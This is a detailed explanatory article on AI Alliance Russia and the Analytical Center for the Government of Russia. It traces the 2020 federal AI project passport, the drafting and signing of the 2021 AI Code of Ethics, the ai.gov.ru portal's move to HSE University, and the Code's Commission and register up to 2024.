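# AI Alliance Russia and the Analytical Center for the Government of Russia

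## The two organizations and the 2020 federal AI plan

AI Alliance Russia (the Alliance) is an association of large Russian companies that develop or use artificial intelligence. The Analytical Center for the Government of the Russian Federation (the Analytical Center) is a state expert organization that works for the Russian cabinet. Their names appear together mainly in connection with the Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics, a voluntary document for civilian AI. Its first adherents signed it in Moscow on 26 October 2021, at a forum paid for by a federal AI project. The government had drawn up the project's plan more than a year earlier, assigning a good deal of work to what later became an office of the Analytical Center and almost none to the Alliance.

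### AI Alliance Russia

The Alliance was founded in 2019. Its early members included Sber, the group around Sberbank, the country's largest bank; the search company Yandex; the telephone operator MTS; the internet company VK, then called Mail.ru Group; the oil producer Gazprom Neft; and the Russian Direct Investment Fund, a sovereign wealth fund. The state controls Sberbank and Gazprom Neft and owns the fund, so the Alliance's corporate membership is not entirely private.

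AI Alliance Russia states on its website that its mission is to lead the development of AI in Russia and secure technological leadership "for Russia and corporate members of the Alliance". The executives who speak for it there come both from technology firms and from companies that buy AI, in steel, petrochemicals, fertilizers, farming and house building. Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy chairman of Sberbank's management board, chairs the supervisory board, which appointed Valeria Vorobyova to run the association in March 2025. The Alliance advises companies on adopting AI, keeps a library of verified use cases, awards a prize and ranks universities by their AI teaching (203 in the 2025 edition). Its member companies and the publisher Prosveshchenie wrote a set of school textbooks on AI that the education ministry has put on the federal list. The Alliance also runs the secretariat of the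 commission that implements the Code.

The Alliance appears to be funded by companies. It appeals on its site to partners "ready to invest your resources", Sberbank and Alfa-Bank have hosted its events, and Rostelecom chairs its club for telecommunications firms. No budget or scale of membership dues has come to light, so it is unclear who pays how much.

### The Analytical Center

Unlike an association under Russian law, the Analytical Center has no members. It is an autonomous nonprofit organization, a legal form for bodies that provide services, and it receives federal budget subsidies under rules the government approves. It is therefore neither a ministry nor an agency, although it serves the cabinet and carries the cabinet's name.

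In November 2020, the Analytical Center for the Government of the Russian Federation offered the government "on-demand information analytics and expert support" on economic and social development, according to its home page. Little of its output at the time concerned AI. It published bulletins on energy, competition, education and social policy, reviews of fuel and energy law, and a human development report for Russia. It also housed project offices, including one for the reform of state control and supervision, led by Mikhail Pryadilnikov, a deputy head of the Center. That reform was part of the "regulatory guillotine", the government's effort to remove old rules. The project offices matter more to the AI plan than the bulletins do, because a ministry that needed staff for a new program could place them at the Center.

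### The project passport

In the decree *О развитии искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации* (2019) ("On the development of artificial intelligence in the Russian Federation"), President Vladimir Putin approved a national AI strategy up to 2030. He gave the government until 15 December 2019 to develop and approve a federal project called "Artificial Intelligence" within the national program for the digital economy. In Russian administration, the official plan of such a project is called a passport. The passport for this project, the Government Commission on Digital Development's *Паспорт федерального проекта "Искусственный интеллект" национальной программы "Цифровая экономика Российской Федерации"* (2020), is an annex to minutes dated 27 August 2020, more than eight months after the president's deadline.

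The project was to run from 1 January 2021 to 31 December 2024. Its curator was Dmitry Chernyshenko, a deputy prime minister. The Ministry of Economic Development was in charge of it. Oksana Tarasenko, a deputy minister, was the project's head, and Rustam Tikhonov, director of the ministry's department for strategic development and innovation, was its administrator. The stated aim was for businesses and citizens to use products built mainly on Russian AI. The planners set out 35 numbered results, each with yearly targets, under seven headings that included software, research, hardware, regulation and the adoption of AI in industry. The project's budget listed amounts for only 14 of these results.

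Result 1.1 is the one that concerns the Analytical Center. It mostly lists duties for a "Center of Expertise" for the federal project, though it is somewhat oddly placed under software development.

The Center of Expertise had to monitor the federal project and the national strategy every year, check the project against the strategy, help revise the strategy's implementation plan, and report on its own work to the ministry. It also had to calculate seven indicators of the project and prepare the methods for calculating them. (The table of indicators in the passport has only six rows, and according to a note at the end, no approved methods existed yet.) The office measuring the project would also be funded by it, answer to the ministry in charge of it, and design the measurement methods, which is a reason to treat the resulting figures with some care.

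A second annual product was an index of how ready companies in priority industries were to adopt AI, with a sample of at least 150 companies. The planners set only one numerical target for result 1.1 as a whole, which was for this index to cover ten industries each year. On paper, the Center of Expertise could have met that target without the forum or the portal.

The Center of Expertise was to develop a national AI portal in Russian and English in 2021, then maintain, audit and improve it every year. The site became ai.gov.ru. The plan also called for a digital tool that would gather information on the successes of technology companies and let users move easily between the services of state development institutions. Another task was a yearly survey of how satisfied people interested in developing AI were with working conditions in Russia. One of the six indicators depended on that survey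 and had neither a baseline nor targets in 2020. The last item covered any other functions that a government resolution might add.

The remaining item is the forum, a public discussion that the Center of Expertise had to hold each year to identify the main ethical questions in the use of AI. Its working title was "Ethics of AI Application". Putin called for an AI ethics code in December 2020, more than three months after the date of the passport, so the forum cannot have started as a response to that call. Result 1.1 does not mention a code, signatories, or companies as co-organizers. Putin's call most likely gave a yearly debate that was already planned a code to produce.

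The Alliance appears in the passport once, under school education. Result 3.1 includes an annual national AI olympiad for school pupils, with advantages in university admission for those who do well, and its organizers were to involve "companies of the Artificial Intelligence Alliance". The passport has no similar provision for the ethics forum. Under result 5.1, which had no budget, a "Center of Competence", distinct from the Center of Expertise, had to report each year on the drafting of AI rules.

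Result 1.1 did have one, entirely from the federal budget. The amounts below are in millions of rubles.

| Year | Result 1.1 | All federal funds for the project | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 229.0 | 6,233.3 | 3.7% |
| 2022 | 217.4 | 8,112.5 | 2.7% |
| 2023 | 222.7 | 7,552.1 | 2.9% |
| 2024 | 228.2 | 7,512.1 | 3.0% |
| Total | 897.3 | 29,410.0 | 3.1% |

Another 6.9 billion rubles was to come from outside the budget, for a total of 36.3 billion. The Center of Expertise was cheap compared with the 6 billion for specialized AI hardware or the 7.1 billion in grants for small firms, open-source developers and start-up support. The budget has no separate line for the forum or the portal, so their planned cost is unknown. These are planning figures, and the government seems to have cut the total later. An undated test copy of the portal's page *National strategy* lists 24.1 billion rubles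 from the budget and 5.1 billion from elsewhere, and names Dmitry Grigorenko as curator instead of Chernyshenko.

### How the Analytical Center got the role

The passport does not mention the Analytical Center. The planners defined the Center of Expertise by its tasks and left the choice of organization to a government resolution on subsidies, due in 2021.

A draft of that resolution followed within five months. The Russian Ministry of Economic Development's *Draft Resolutions have been Prepared Concerning the Allocation of 16.5 Billion Rubles* (2021) covers seven sets of subsidy rules that the ministry had put up for an anti-corruption review by January. The seventh gives the Analytical Center a subsidy for running a "separate subdivision", the Center of Expertise. The sums are 229 million rubles for 2021, 217.4 million for 2022 and 222.7 million for 2023, the same as in the passport. The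 match in office name, project and sums leaves little doubt that the ministry had chosen the Analytical Center. The other drafts name recipients such as the Skolkovo Foundation, which supports technology companies, and National Priorities, which was to run a publicity campaign for trust in AI. The Alliance is not a recipient, which is consistent with its being funded by its members.

A draft does not prove that the government adopted the rules. The Higher School of Economics (HSE), a Moscow university that planned in 2022 to take over the office, provides better evidence in its founding concept for a National Center for AI Development, *Концепция Национального центра развития искусственного интеллекта при Правительстве Российской Федерации* (2022). HSE calls the new center the successor to the Analytical Center's Center of Expertise and says the older office was formed and worked on the basis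 of Government Resolution No. 690 of 9 July 2015, on subsidies to the Analytical Center.

The 2015 resolution cannot originally have provided for a project that the president ordered in 2019. The government probably amended its existing subsidy rules in 2021 instead of issuing the seventh draft as a separate act. The text of such an amendment has not been found, so the exact wording that gave the Analytical Center the role is unconfirmed, though it is well documented that the Center held it.

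HSE also describes the office's leadership and structure. Sergey Nakvasin, a deputy head of the Analytical Center, had led it since 2021, after four years at Digital Economy, a nonprofit that brings companies and the state together on digital policy. The office had three departments, for communications and international work, analysis, and digital services, as well as groups for monitoring the federal project, expert support and financial reporting. HSE wanted 36 staff for its successor and planned to draw them from the existing team. HSE expected the index to be based on more than 2,000 organizations in 15 industries, up from the 150 companies in ten industries that the planners had asked for in 2020. The survey was to include over 2,500 questionnaires and 50 expert interviews.

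The passport of the federal AI project lists a curator, a head and an administrator but no operator, so in the passport's terms the Analytical Center was not the project's "operator". The word is used more narrowly, for an organization that handles one subsidized measure. In the ministry's third draft, for example, the nonprofit Russia – Country of Possibilities is the operator for AI hackathons and lectures, which does not imply that it ran the federal project. Neither the passport nor the draft contains a general legal definition of the term. It is safe to say that the Analytical Center received the subsidy for result 1.1 and, through the Center of Expertise, monitored a project that the Ministry of Economic Development managed.

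The title does fit one other measure. According to Skoltech's *Russian government announces competitive selection of AI research centers* (2021), the Analytical Center operated the grant competition that opened on 15 July 2021, with 5.4 billion rubles for research centers in 14 areas of AI. The competition was result 2.1 of the federal project and had its own budget, about six times that of the Center of Expertise. A working group of 16 experts under Chernyshenko, rather than the Analytical Center, chose the winners, according to RUSSOFT's *Six AI Research Centers in Russia Chosen for Grants of $14 Million* (2021). It picked six of 36 applicants, including HSE and Skoltech, a technical university outside Moscow. The Analytical Center was still involved in March 2023, when it presented the plan for a second round together with the National Center for AI Development, according to *Представлена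 концепция отбора исследовательских центров в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2023) by ANO Digital Economy, Nakvasin's former employer.

The Analytical Center also built up its contacts in AI during 2021. On 14 April it held an expert discussion about the past year in AI and new analytical work. The Institute of the Information Society, a Moscow research body, covered the event in *Yuri Hohlov took part in an expert discussion of the industries' readiness* (2021). On 4 June, at the St. Petersburg International Economic Forum, the Center's head, Konstantin Kalinin, signed an AI cooperation agreement with the president of Skoltech that covered joint research and the drafting of technical and legal rules (Skoltech, 2021). There is no known agreement of this kind between the Center and the Alliance.

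## Drafting the Code of Ethics and the first forum, 2021

Vladimir Putin had raised the idea of ethical rules for AI before the government planned a yearly forum on the subject. On 9 November 2019, at AI Journey, a conference that Sberbank organizes, he suggested that professionals and companies draw up moral rules for interaction between people and AI, according to TASS's *Putin suggests drafting moral standards for human interaction with artificial intelligence*. He called for a code at the same conference on 4 December 2020. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020), a newsletter from an American research organization, covers this part of the speech in one sentence of its summary. According to TASS's *First code of ethics of artificial intelligence signed in Russia*, Putin wanted an "internal" code, with professionals and business taking part in forming its principles.

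He was asking the industry to write its own rules. In the same speech, he also asked the government for bills that would permit legal experiments with AI and give developers access to big data, including the state's.

CNA also reports that Sberbank's competence center for AI developed the final version of the federal AI project. So Sberbank, a leading member of the Alliance, had helped write the state plan under which the Analytical Center held its forum, and the Alliance and the Center were less separate than their legal forms suggest.

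### Drafting and consultation

The Alliance drafted the Code during 2021, and most of the people known to have worked on it came from its member companies. Andrey Neznamov, who ran Sberbank's center for AI regulation, also headed the Alliance's working group on regulation and presented the draft in public. Elena Suragina of MTS was a co-author, according to AI Alliance Russia's *Alliance experts participate in discussion on ethics in AI at OpenTalks.AI* (2022). Experts from HSE University also took part, including, according to the university, its director of legal research, Ruslan Ibragimov. That autumn Kommersant (2021), in a supplement on the forum, quoted a Ruslan Ibragimov as a vice-president of MTS. This is probably the same man, in which case the academic contribution was not wholly independent of the corporate one.

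Alexander Kraynov, who directed AI development at Yandex, told the forum why one clause of the Code protects the rights of each individual as well as those of people in general. He said that a company with a dominant market position could not allow its algorithms to discriminate against even a very small group, and should stop using any that did, however much most users gained.

The Federation Council, the upper house of parliament, then held a round table on the draft, which the Alliance reported on 16 September 2021. The Civic Chamber, a consultative body for public organizations, and ANO Digital Economy also held discussions. The Alliance later said that more than 1,000 experts were involved, while Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko gave a figure of more than 500, with over 300 proposals on the text, according to TASS's *Over 100 organizations will sign Code on AI ethics* (2021).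 Nobody has published a list of the proposals or the resulting changes, so it is hard to tell how much the consultation altered the draft.

### The forum at TASS

The first international forum "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence: The Beginning of Trust" took place on 26 October 2021 at the state news agency TASS in Moscow. The Analytical Center organized it, according to *AI Ethics Code*, AI Alliance Russia's brochure for prospective signatories. This fits the Center's duty under the project passport to hold a yearly discussion of AI ethics. The attribution is also more credible because the Alliance is crediting another organization with the event.

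Sergey Nakvasin, deputy head of the Analytical Center, spoke on its behalf. TASS reported only one remark from him, that about 20 countries were dealing with the ethics of AI. HSE University does not list him among the plenary speakers, who included Chernyshenko, Tatyana Matveeva of the presidential administration, the heads of MTS and Yandex in Russia, Alexander Vedyakhin of Sberbank, Natalya Kasperskaya of the security company InfoWatch, and the film director Fyodor Bondarchuk. Sergey Kiriyenko, first deputy chief of the presidential staff, also attended.

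The speakers did not all agree. Kommersant reported that Yakov Somov, director of the education company Lektorium, thought startups should ignore ethics and seek profit, leaving moral questions to the state and the corporations they supplied. Andrzej Arshavsky, head of data analysis at Gazprom Neft, replied that a company buying a product had to be sure it would do no harm. The Code does not apply to military systems, but Alexander Osadchuk of the defense ministry wanted "guaranteed control" over work on "strong" AI, meaning systems able to think and decide for themselves.

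The signing also demonstrated Gosklyuch, the free state service for mobile electronic signatures that signatories used. According to TASS, it had not been used to sign agreements before. The Alliance's six early members all signed, as did Rostelecom, the nuclear corporation Rosatom, InfoWatch, the property platform Cian, the Skolkovo Foundation and a group of universities and research institutes.

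The number of organizations that joined on the first day is uncertain. In an interview with Kommersant a month later, Chernyshenko named 25 organizations. Seven of them had joined at AI Journey after the forum, which leaves 18. HSE University lists 17, including the Kurchatov Institute and the Sirius educational center, which are not among Chernyshenko's 25. The Analytical Center and the Ministry of Economic Development appear on neither list.

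### Who wrote the Code

Accounts of the Center's part in the drafting vary. TASS wrote that the Alliance authored the Code "jointly with" the Analytical Center and the Ministry of Economic Development. A second TASS dispatch that day repeated this but is not independent evidence. HSE University, whose own staff had been involved, wrote that the Code was developed at the Alliance "together with" the Center and the ministry. Kommersant credited the Alliance and the Center but did not mention the ministry. RAO's *Neural networks have gained their own code* (2021), a news item from the Russian authors' society, says all three took part in the drafting.

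AI Alliance Russia's accounts of the Center's role in developing the Code differ. *AI Ethics Code discussed at the Civic Chamber* says that Alliance members developed the draft "together with" the Center and the ministry, while *AI Ethics Code discussed at the Federation Council* (2021) says that the Alliance developed it "with the support of" both. The Alliance's announcement of the signing also uses the word "support" and adds the presidential administration to the supporters. The Alliance's brochure gives the Center a still smaller role, saying that the Alliance created the Code with state support and listing the Center as one of four bodies whose experts discussed it.

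The first two wordings date from before the signing, when the text was still a draft. The Alliance therefore does not seem to have changed its account later, and it probably never chose its words with authorship in mind. Each organization also had some interest in the matter, since the Center had a federal project to report on and the Alliance wanted companies to see the Code as their own.

The Alliance clearly led the work. Everyone named as having worked on the text belonged to a member company or to HSE, and no clause can be traced to the Center or its staff. But the Alliance itself used the phrase "together with", which would be an odd way to describe a body that had only commented on a finished draft. The safest description is that the Alliance drafted the Code with the participation of the Analytical Center and the ministry. TASS called the Center a "joint author", which may be right,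 but nothing known about the drafting confirms it.

### The principles

AI Alliance Russia's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* applies only to matters that Russian law and technical regulation do not already govern. Its first section has six principles. The main priority is to protect people's rights and interests, which includes respecting their autonomy, complying with the law and checking that algorithms do not intentionally discriminate. Openly declared rules that treat groups of users differently do not count as discrimination. Under the second principle, those who create and use AI must act responsibly, taking more care where risks are greater, protecting data and telling people they are dealing with a machine when their rights are at stake. It also puts the use of "strong" AI under state control. Under the third and fourth, humans always bear responsibility for what AI systems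 do, and developers should apply the technology where it benefits people. The fifth places the development of AI above competition, so companies should warn each other of critical vulnerabilities and make data more available. The last calls for truthful information about what AI can do and what risks it carries.

### How an organization joins

Section 2 of the Code sets out how it works in practice. A Moscow company that sells software to help doctors read X-rays, for example, would qualify as an "AI Actor", the Code's term for anyone involved in the life cycle of an AI system in Russia. The definition is broad, so the hospital that buys the software could also join the Code, as could the supplier of the X-ray images, a foreign partner, or an official who writes standards for such products.

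To join the Code, a company applies to the Commission for the implementation of the Code. In practice, according to the AI Alliance Russia brochure, it downloads a form from the Alliance's website and sends the Alliance a scan of the completed form. The Commission considers the application, but the Code contains no criteria for accepting or refusing one. If the Commission agrees, it enters the company in a public online register. By joining, the company commits to following the Code's recommendations.

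The first signatories cannot have gone through all of this, because the Commission had not yet been set up in October 2021. On AI Alliance Russia's *AI Ethics Code* website, the news of its creation comes after news of a conference session held in February 2022.

Next, the company appoints an ethics officer, who is responsible for carrying out the Code and answers questions from other participants. The Code only encourages signatories to name someone on joining, where possible, or within two months, although Kommersant reported that they "must" do so within two months. The company may also set up an internal ethics commission to discuss disputed cases.

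Under the Code, joining and following it "may be taken into account" when support measures are granted and in dealings between AI Actors. For the X-ray company, this might mean an advantage in applying for a grant or in selling to a large customer that has also signed. But the Code does not specify which support measures are meant, how much weight membership should carry or who would check that an applicant follows the rules. A grant-giver in a hurry would probably check only the register, because good conduct is much harder to verify than an entry.

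Little else in the Code would require the company to prove anything. Certification is voluntary. The Code encourages companies to assess risks, and for critical applications it welcomes assessment by a neutral third party or an authorized official body "in special cases", provided that the developer's trade secrets stay protected. Ibragimov overstated this when he told HSE University that the Code "prescribes the need for an independent assessment" of risks. There is no audit, penalty or procedure for removing a signatory from the register.

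The Alliance has the central administrative role. In the Code's English version, it carries out "the activities of the Commission and the conduct of its secretariat". The Russian version is slightly narrower. It says the Alliance provides for the Commission's activities, which suggests staff and organization more than decisions. Both versions add "with the participation of other interested organizations". The Analytical Center could be one of these, and government agencies may have representatives in the Commission's working groups. But the Code does not name the Center or give it a formal role in administering the Code, whatever it contributed to the drafting.

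### Soft rules and self-oversight

The companies and the government gave similar reasons for preferring a voluntary code. Chernyshenko told Kommersant that self-regulation could respond quickly in fields such as driverless transport and medicine, and could reduce the risk of mistakes where strict rules were not yet possible. Rustam Tikhonov, the official who administered the federal project, pointed out that a driverless quarry truck and a driverless passenger plane carry very different risks, and he expected rules to vary accordingly. *Discussions on Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Abramova, Milyaeva and colleagues, 2021), a review from MGIMO, a diplomatic university that signed the code, adds that legislators who act before they have studied a new technology risk holding it back.

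Companies also had commercial reasons. Kraynov called users' trust a business's most valuable capital and the Code a way to increase it. Arshavsky told the forum that signing was a declaration and "in a good sense" an advertising campaign, and that coercion would kill everything good in it. Ibragimov argued that if enough companies followed the Code, its rules could become business custom, which is a source of law in Russia. That would give the rules some legal force without a new statute, but only if companies applied them as well as signing the Code.

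The obvious objection is that the companies oversee themselves. They led the drafting, their association runs the secretariat, and a manager from Sberbank chairs the Commission. The Code would give a patient harmed by the X-ray software no right to compensation, and the company would risk little more than embarrassment. Irina Rukavishnikova, a senior member of the Federation Council, said at a round table there that having a code did not settle the matter and that its principles should become law, according to AI Alliance Russia's own report. Olga Minaeva of the software company ABBYY wanted binding requirements in sensitive fields such as medicine. The state could, for example, direct its companies to work only with developers who had adopted the Code and kept to it. Kristian Bartholin, from the Council of Europe's committee on AI, told the forum that without a system of responsibility the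 social consequences could be extremely destructive.

Defenders of the Code can reply that the Commission also includes people from outside the companies. The roster on the AI Alliance Russia website, which dates from some years after the signing, lists 23 members. Half a dozen are academics, others come from medicine and the legal profession, and one, Sergey Astakhov, is an official of the Analytical Center. Anyone can report unethical use to the Commission. A working group also has the task of setting compliance criteria and assessing signatories against them, which goes further than the 2021 text.

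This answers part of the objection, since an outsider can at least ask a question and company members sit alongside others. But the compliance group includes people from Sberbank, the Skolkovo Foundation and Bauman University, all of which had joined by November 2021, and no published finding against a signatory has come to light. At the forum, Alexander Tormasov, the rector of Innopolis University, had proposed a stricter process in which any claim that a technology is ethical would face a series of tests, with different people writing the tests, applying them and checking the results. The Code does not require these roles to be separate.

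The Code operates alongside the law, which signatories still have to obey, and the state can legislate where self-regulation fails. Chernyshenko ruled out binding ethical rules only until the government saw direct risks of violations. He also told Kommersant that the government would use the yearly ethics forum to assess how quickly organizations were adopting the principles and to work on removing obstacles. As the forum's organizer, the Analytical Center could therefore help track the Code's progress, although the Code gave it no such role.

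## The ai.gov.ru portal and the tracking of the Code, 2021 to 2024

In September 2022, less than a year after the first ethics forum, a new center at HSE University took over the forum and the national AI portal from the Analytical Center. The Alliance kept the register of the Code's signatories on its own separate website, which is easy to confuse with the portal because both carry material about the Code.

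### How the portal moved to HSE University

In its October 2021 newsletter, CNA reported that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed a decree in July creating an AI center inside the Analytical Center. This center, evidently the Center of Expertise, was to launch the portal by the end of the year. It is unclear whether it did. In June 2022, HSE still wrote that the portal would bring together reliable data, news, industry cases and expert reviews. By September the portal had the address ai.gov.ru, but no announcement of a launch has been found.

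HSE's academic council dealt with the concept for the National Center for AI Development on 24 June 2022. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko announced the center on 17 August at a military technology forum, according to TASS's *Center for AI development affiliated to Russian government to be launched* (2022). It had opened by 9 September, with Nakvasin, from the Analytical Center, as its director, according to Interfax's *National Center for AI Development opens in Russia* (2022). Its tasks included the portal, the index of industries' readiness for AI, the ethics forum and the monitoring of AI indicators, all of which had been the Analytical Center's. (The AI Development Center is a different organization. The government decided to create it at the Analytical Center in June 2025, according to Interfax's *Russia setting up Artificial Intelligence Development Center* (2025).)

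The National Center had the government in its name, but HSE's concept made it a unit of the university, which would receive a federal subsidy for it. The Ministry of Economic Development had to approve the choice of director and the yearly plan. HSE wrote that the center would serve the federal project and expand the university's own expertise, but this does not explain why the government took the work away from the Analytical Center. HSE planned to keep the same director, staff and departments, so the move probably changed who employed the staff more than what they did.

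The arrangement created a conflict of interest, because HSE ran one of the six research centers that had won state grants in 2021, and the new office's tasks included supporting those centers. The office's performance measures were also undemanding. One was the share of planned activities that the ministry confirmed as done. The others were counts of readiness indices, ethics forums, analytical reports and online portals. The office could have done well on all of them even if its forums were of little interest and nobody read its portals.

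The Analytical Center kept some of its AI work. In March 2023 it had a department for AI research centers, with Sergey Astakhov as deputy head, according to ANO Digital Economy. An older version of AI Alliance Russia's ethics page, apparently from autumn 2022, lists Astakhov under the National Center instead. He may have moved there with the others and later returned to the Analytical Center.

After the move, HSE University was the portal's registered owner and took users' questions at its own e-mail address, according to its cookie policy for the site, *Политика использования Cookies*, which seems to date from November 2023. The National Center, as part of the university, ran the site. Before the move, the Analytical Center was responsible for developing the portal, but no legal notice from that period has been found, so the registered owner at the time is unconfirmed.

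### What the portal published

By the spring of 2024, Russia's national AI portal published news, a monthly ranking of topics and newsmakers, and quarterly digests of foreign AI documents and of AI use in Russian industries and regions. Visitors could ask questions of a chatbot called BYaMchik, whose name is a pun on the Russian abbreviation for a large language model. One part of a special project on the "AI singularity", the idea of a technology that surpasses human intelligence, was titled "Alice instead of grandmother".

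Much of the rest of the portal described state policy. It had a page on the national strategy and the federal project. Its *Research* page listed the state-funded research centers and reported 451 papers by Russian scientists at leading conferences from 2021 to 2023. Its *Regulatory* page covered 100 national AI standards and 11 experimental legal regimes, which allow companies to test driverless vehicles and medical AI under relaxed rules. In autumn 2024 the portal also had early results on regional government, which showed that more than 30% of executive bodies used AI in the three leading regions (Moscow Region, Khanty-Mansi and Yamal-Nenets).

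The Alliance's contribution to this work is hard to find. The portal's signatory figures presumably came from the Alliance's register, though the site gave no source. In the portal's *National Center for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, an unnamed speaker for the center said it was "launching joint projects with Alliance companies", without naming any. The portal does not seem to have been one of these projects.

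The Alliance appears more often in the portal's list of presidential instructions. The president told the government to work with the Alliance on tasks including awards for young scientists and a ranking of universities by their AI teaching, so the ranking that the Alliance now publishes seems to have begun as a state assignment. According to the portal's *Operational headquarters*, a government headquarters set up in July 2023 to speed up and check work on such instructions counted a national university ranking among its achievements. In these cases the Alliance dealt with the government as a whole, and the Analytical Center had no stated part.

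The portal's ethics section attributes the Code to "experts from the AI Alliance" and credits the Analytical Center's Center of Expertise with organizing the first forum. In September 2024 the National Center again named the Alliance as the developer, together with academics and with the ministry's support, according to *Russia*, a news item from the legal research service DataGuidance. But in October 2021 CNA reported that the Code was under development at the Analytical Center's new AI office, in collaboration with the ministry, and did not mention the Alliance.

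The National Center's account deserves more weight than CNA's, which summarized Russian-language reports at second hand. If HSE carried out its hiring plan, the Center's staff came largely from the office in question, and they had no obvious reason to leave out their own share of the drafting. Their account supports the view that the Alliance led the work.

### The Commission

The signatories of the Code and their ethics officers established the Commission to implement it at a general meeting on 30 May 2022, seven months after the Code was first signed, according to AI Alliance Russia's *A Commission on AI Ethics has been established in Russia*. They elected Andrey Neznamov of Sberbank as chairman, along with nine other members. Five of the nine came from universities, and one each came from Yandex, MTS, the Skolkovo Foundation and the Center for Strategic Research, a think tank. None of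 the ten came from the Analytical Center or the ministry.

Under the Commission's rules, which appear to date from the same month, ethics officers elect its members for two years, with equal representation for companies on one side and scientific and public organizations on the other. The Commission must meet at least once a quarter. The Alliance, as its secretariat, arranges the meetings, takes the minutes, runs the votes and keeps the register. It should publish each new signatory within one working day of the decision to admit it. The Commission must report each year to a supervisory council on how signatories are implementing the Code. The council is meant to bring together the authorities, business, expert organizations and religious denominations.

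No minutes or yearly reports have come to light to confirm that the Commission kept to this timetable. Its advice is easier to trace, since the headlines on AI Alliance Russia's ethics site include recommendations on digital services, self-driving cars, the transparency of algorithms and digital simulations. One working group dealt with recommendation services, such as those that choose what a user sees in a news feed or an online shop. Its members came mostly from companies that run such services, including Yandex, VK, Ozon and Sberbank, and its two heads were from MTS and an association of online video firms. The members knew how the systems worked, but none of them obviously represented users.

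The ethics officers re-elected Neznamov in July 2024, and the new Commission had more members from medicine and law, according to AI Alliance Russia's *The new composition of the Commission for the Implementation of the AI* (2024). Astakhov, by then at the Analytical Center, became an observer at the same time, which gave the Center its only known seat on the Commission. Observers can speak but not vote, and the rules say they must come from outside the signatories. Yet the Analytical Center was on the Alliance's list of signatories by November 2024. It may have signed after the vote, or the Commission may not have applied its rule strictly.

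### The growth of the register

The Alliance recruited signatories mainly at conferences. In 2022 it held signing ceremonies at events on digital industry, medical technology and Siberian science, and at the Eastern Economic Forum in Vladivostok. In 2023 fifteen foreign companies signed the Code at the Russia–Africa forum. Organizations from Belarus signed in 2023 and 2024.

| Date | Signatories | Source of the figure |
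|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | about 30 | AI Alliance Russia |
| May 2022 | more than four dozen | AI Alliance Russia |
| End of 2022 | more than 160 | Russia's national AI portal |
| 2023 | more than 200 | AI Alliance Russia |
| 26 July 2024 | more than 380 | AI Alliance Russia |
| 18 September 2024 | 820 | National Center, in DataGuidance |

The last jump came from the International Technology Congress in September 2024, where 423 organizations signed, more than in the previous three years combined. Subtracting them from the total of 820 leaves 397, which is consistent with the July figure. But 423 applications would be a lot for a commission of volunteers to examine carefully, although the rules let it set aside doubtful ones for discussion.

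In November 2024 the numbering on the Alliance's published list ran to only 325, less than half of the 820 announced two months earlier and fewer than in July. The secretariat may have been slow to add names, but an outsider could not have checked the announced total against the list.

State bodies make up a noticeable part of the total. In 2024 the portal listed 383 organizations, 44 federal and 19 regional executive bodies, and 27 foreign organizations, but did not make clear whether the 383 included the others. Under the rules, the Commission does not consider how government bodies, courts, regulators or the central bank implement the Code. A ministry could therefore sign the Code and add to the count without answering to the Commission for its conduct.

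### Later forums and the white paper

The first forum, in 2021, had been mostly online. According to the portal, about 180 of the 5,500 participants attended in person. The portal's count of 17 organizations joining there matches HSE University's list, but HSE owned the portal, so the match is hardly independent confirmation.

Three more forums took place by the end of 2024. The second seems to have taken place in 2022, when more than 40 experts discussed subjects such as the barriers to applying ethical principles on a large scale. The third, "Generation GPT. Red Lines", was in autumn 2023 and included the first awards for AI ethics. The portal's figures, probably for the same event, are 60 speakers, 300 experts in the hall and more than 15,000 people online, with round tables in 14 regions. The fourth, "Ethics in Artificial Intelligence: A Window of Opportunity", was at Moscow's World Trade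 Center on 9 October 2024. It had over 70 speakers, and 16 organizations joined the Code there.

The organizer of these three forums is less certain than that of the first. The National Center probably organized them, or at least the last two. It took over the duty in September 2022, the number of forums was one of the measures for its subsidy, and it advertised the 2024 event across its portal. However, no available account of the forums identifies an organizer. The Alliance reported the signings and awards on its own site, so it took an interest and may have taken part, but this does not show that it was a co-organizer.

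The Commission also drew on four years of forum discussions for its longest publication, a white paper on AI ethics, which it presented at AI Journey in December 2024, according to AI Alliance Russia's *The AI Alliance Presents a White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2024). Its other sources were research, international documents, surveys, and the views of developers and users. The paper deals with more than 40 questions, on subjects including data privacy, decisions made by machines, digital simulations of people and responsibility for the use of AI. The Alliance presented it as a starting point for debate rather than a source of definitive answers. Nothing in the Alliance's description suggests that the Commission used the paper to assess how signatories behaved.

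### What was monitored

The word "monitoring" is often used for both the federal project and the Code, but it refers to largely unrelated activities. The Center of Expertise, and later the National Center, carried out the state's yearly monitoring of the federal project and the national strategy, which measured things such as scientific output, investment, patents and the use of AI in industry. For example, the science ministry's *В 2024 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили контрольные значения* reports 165 Russian articles on AI in top-quartile journals for 2024, against a target of 90. HSE's long list of things for the National Center to monitor included public opinion and foreign experience but not the Code, although the center was also supposed to promote ethical self-regulation.

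The Alliance's register counts the organizations that have joined. A rising total is evidence that the Alliance was good at recruiting and that joining required little of signatories. It is weak evidence of how signatories behaved, because a company that ignored the Code after signing would count the same as one that reorganized its work around it.

Only the Commission had the task of checking whether signatories complied. When it was created, Neznamov said that Russia had already developed "the tools to monitor compliance" with the Code. That was premature, since the Alliance wrote in the same announcement that a working group would develop the criteria. The rules give the Commission stronger formal powers than anything in the Code itself. It can ask signatories for information and propose that the supervisory council expel those who break the Code. But ethics officers may withhold confidential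 material, and if an officer repeatedly fails to answer without good reason, the secretariat can only ask the company to appoint someone else.

In July 2024 Neznamov, the Commission's chairman, summed up its first two years. AI Alliance Russia reported that he listed more than 20 signing rounds, participants from 21 jurisdictions, declarations on responsible exports and generative AI, the working groups' recommendations and the coming white paper. The reported list included no compliance assessments or expulsions. The Commission may have handled cases in private, but Neznamov would have had good reason to mention a completed round of checks.

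No known document shows the Alliance and the Analytical Center jointly monitoring the Code. The rules give the Analytical Center no part in the work, and the group responsible for assessing compliance had no members from the Analytical Center or the National Center. Astakhov did belong to the group on best practices, which collected examples of how companies had dealt with ethical problems and decided which ones to recommend.

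## The new government AI center and the AI law, 2025 and 2026

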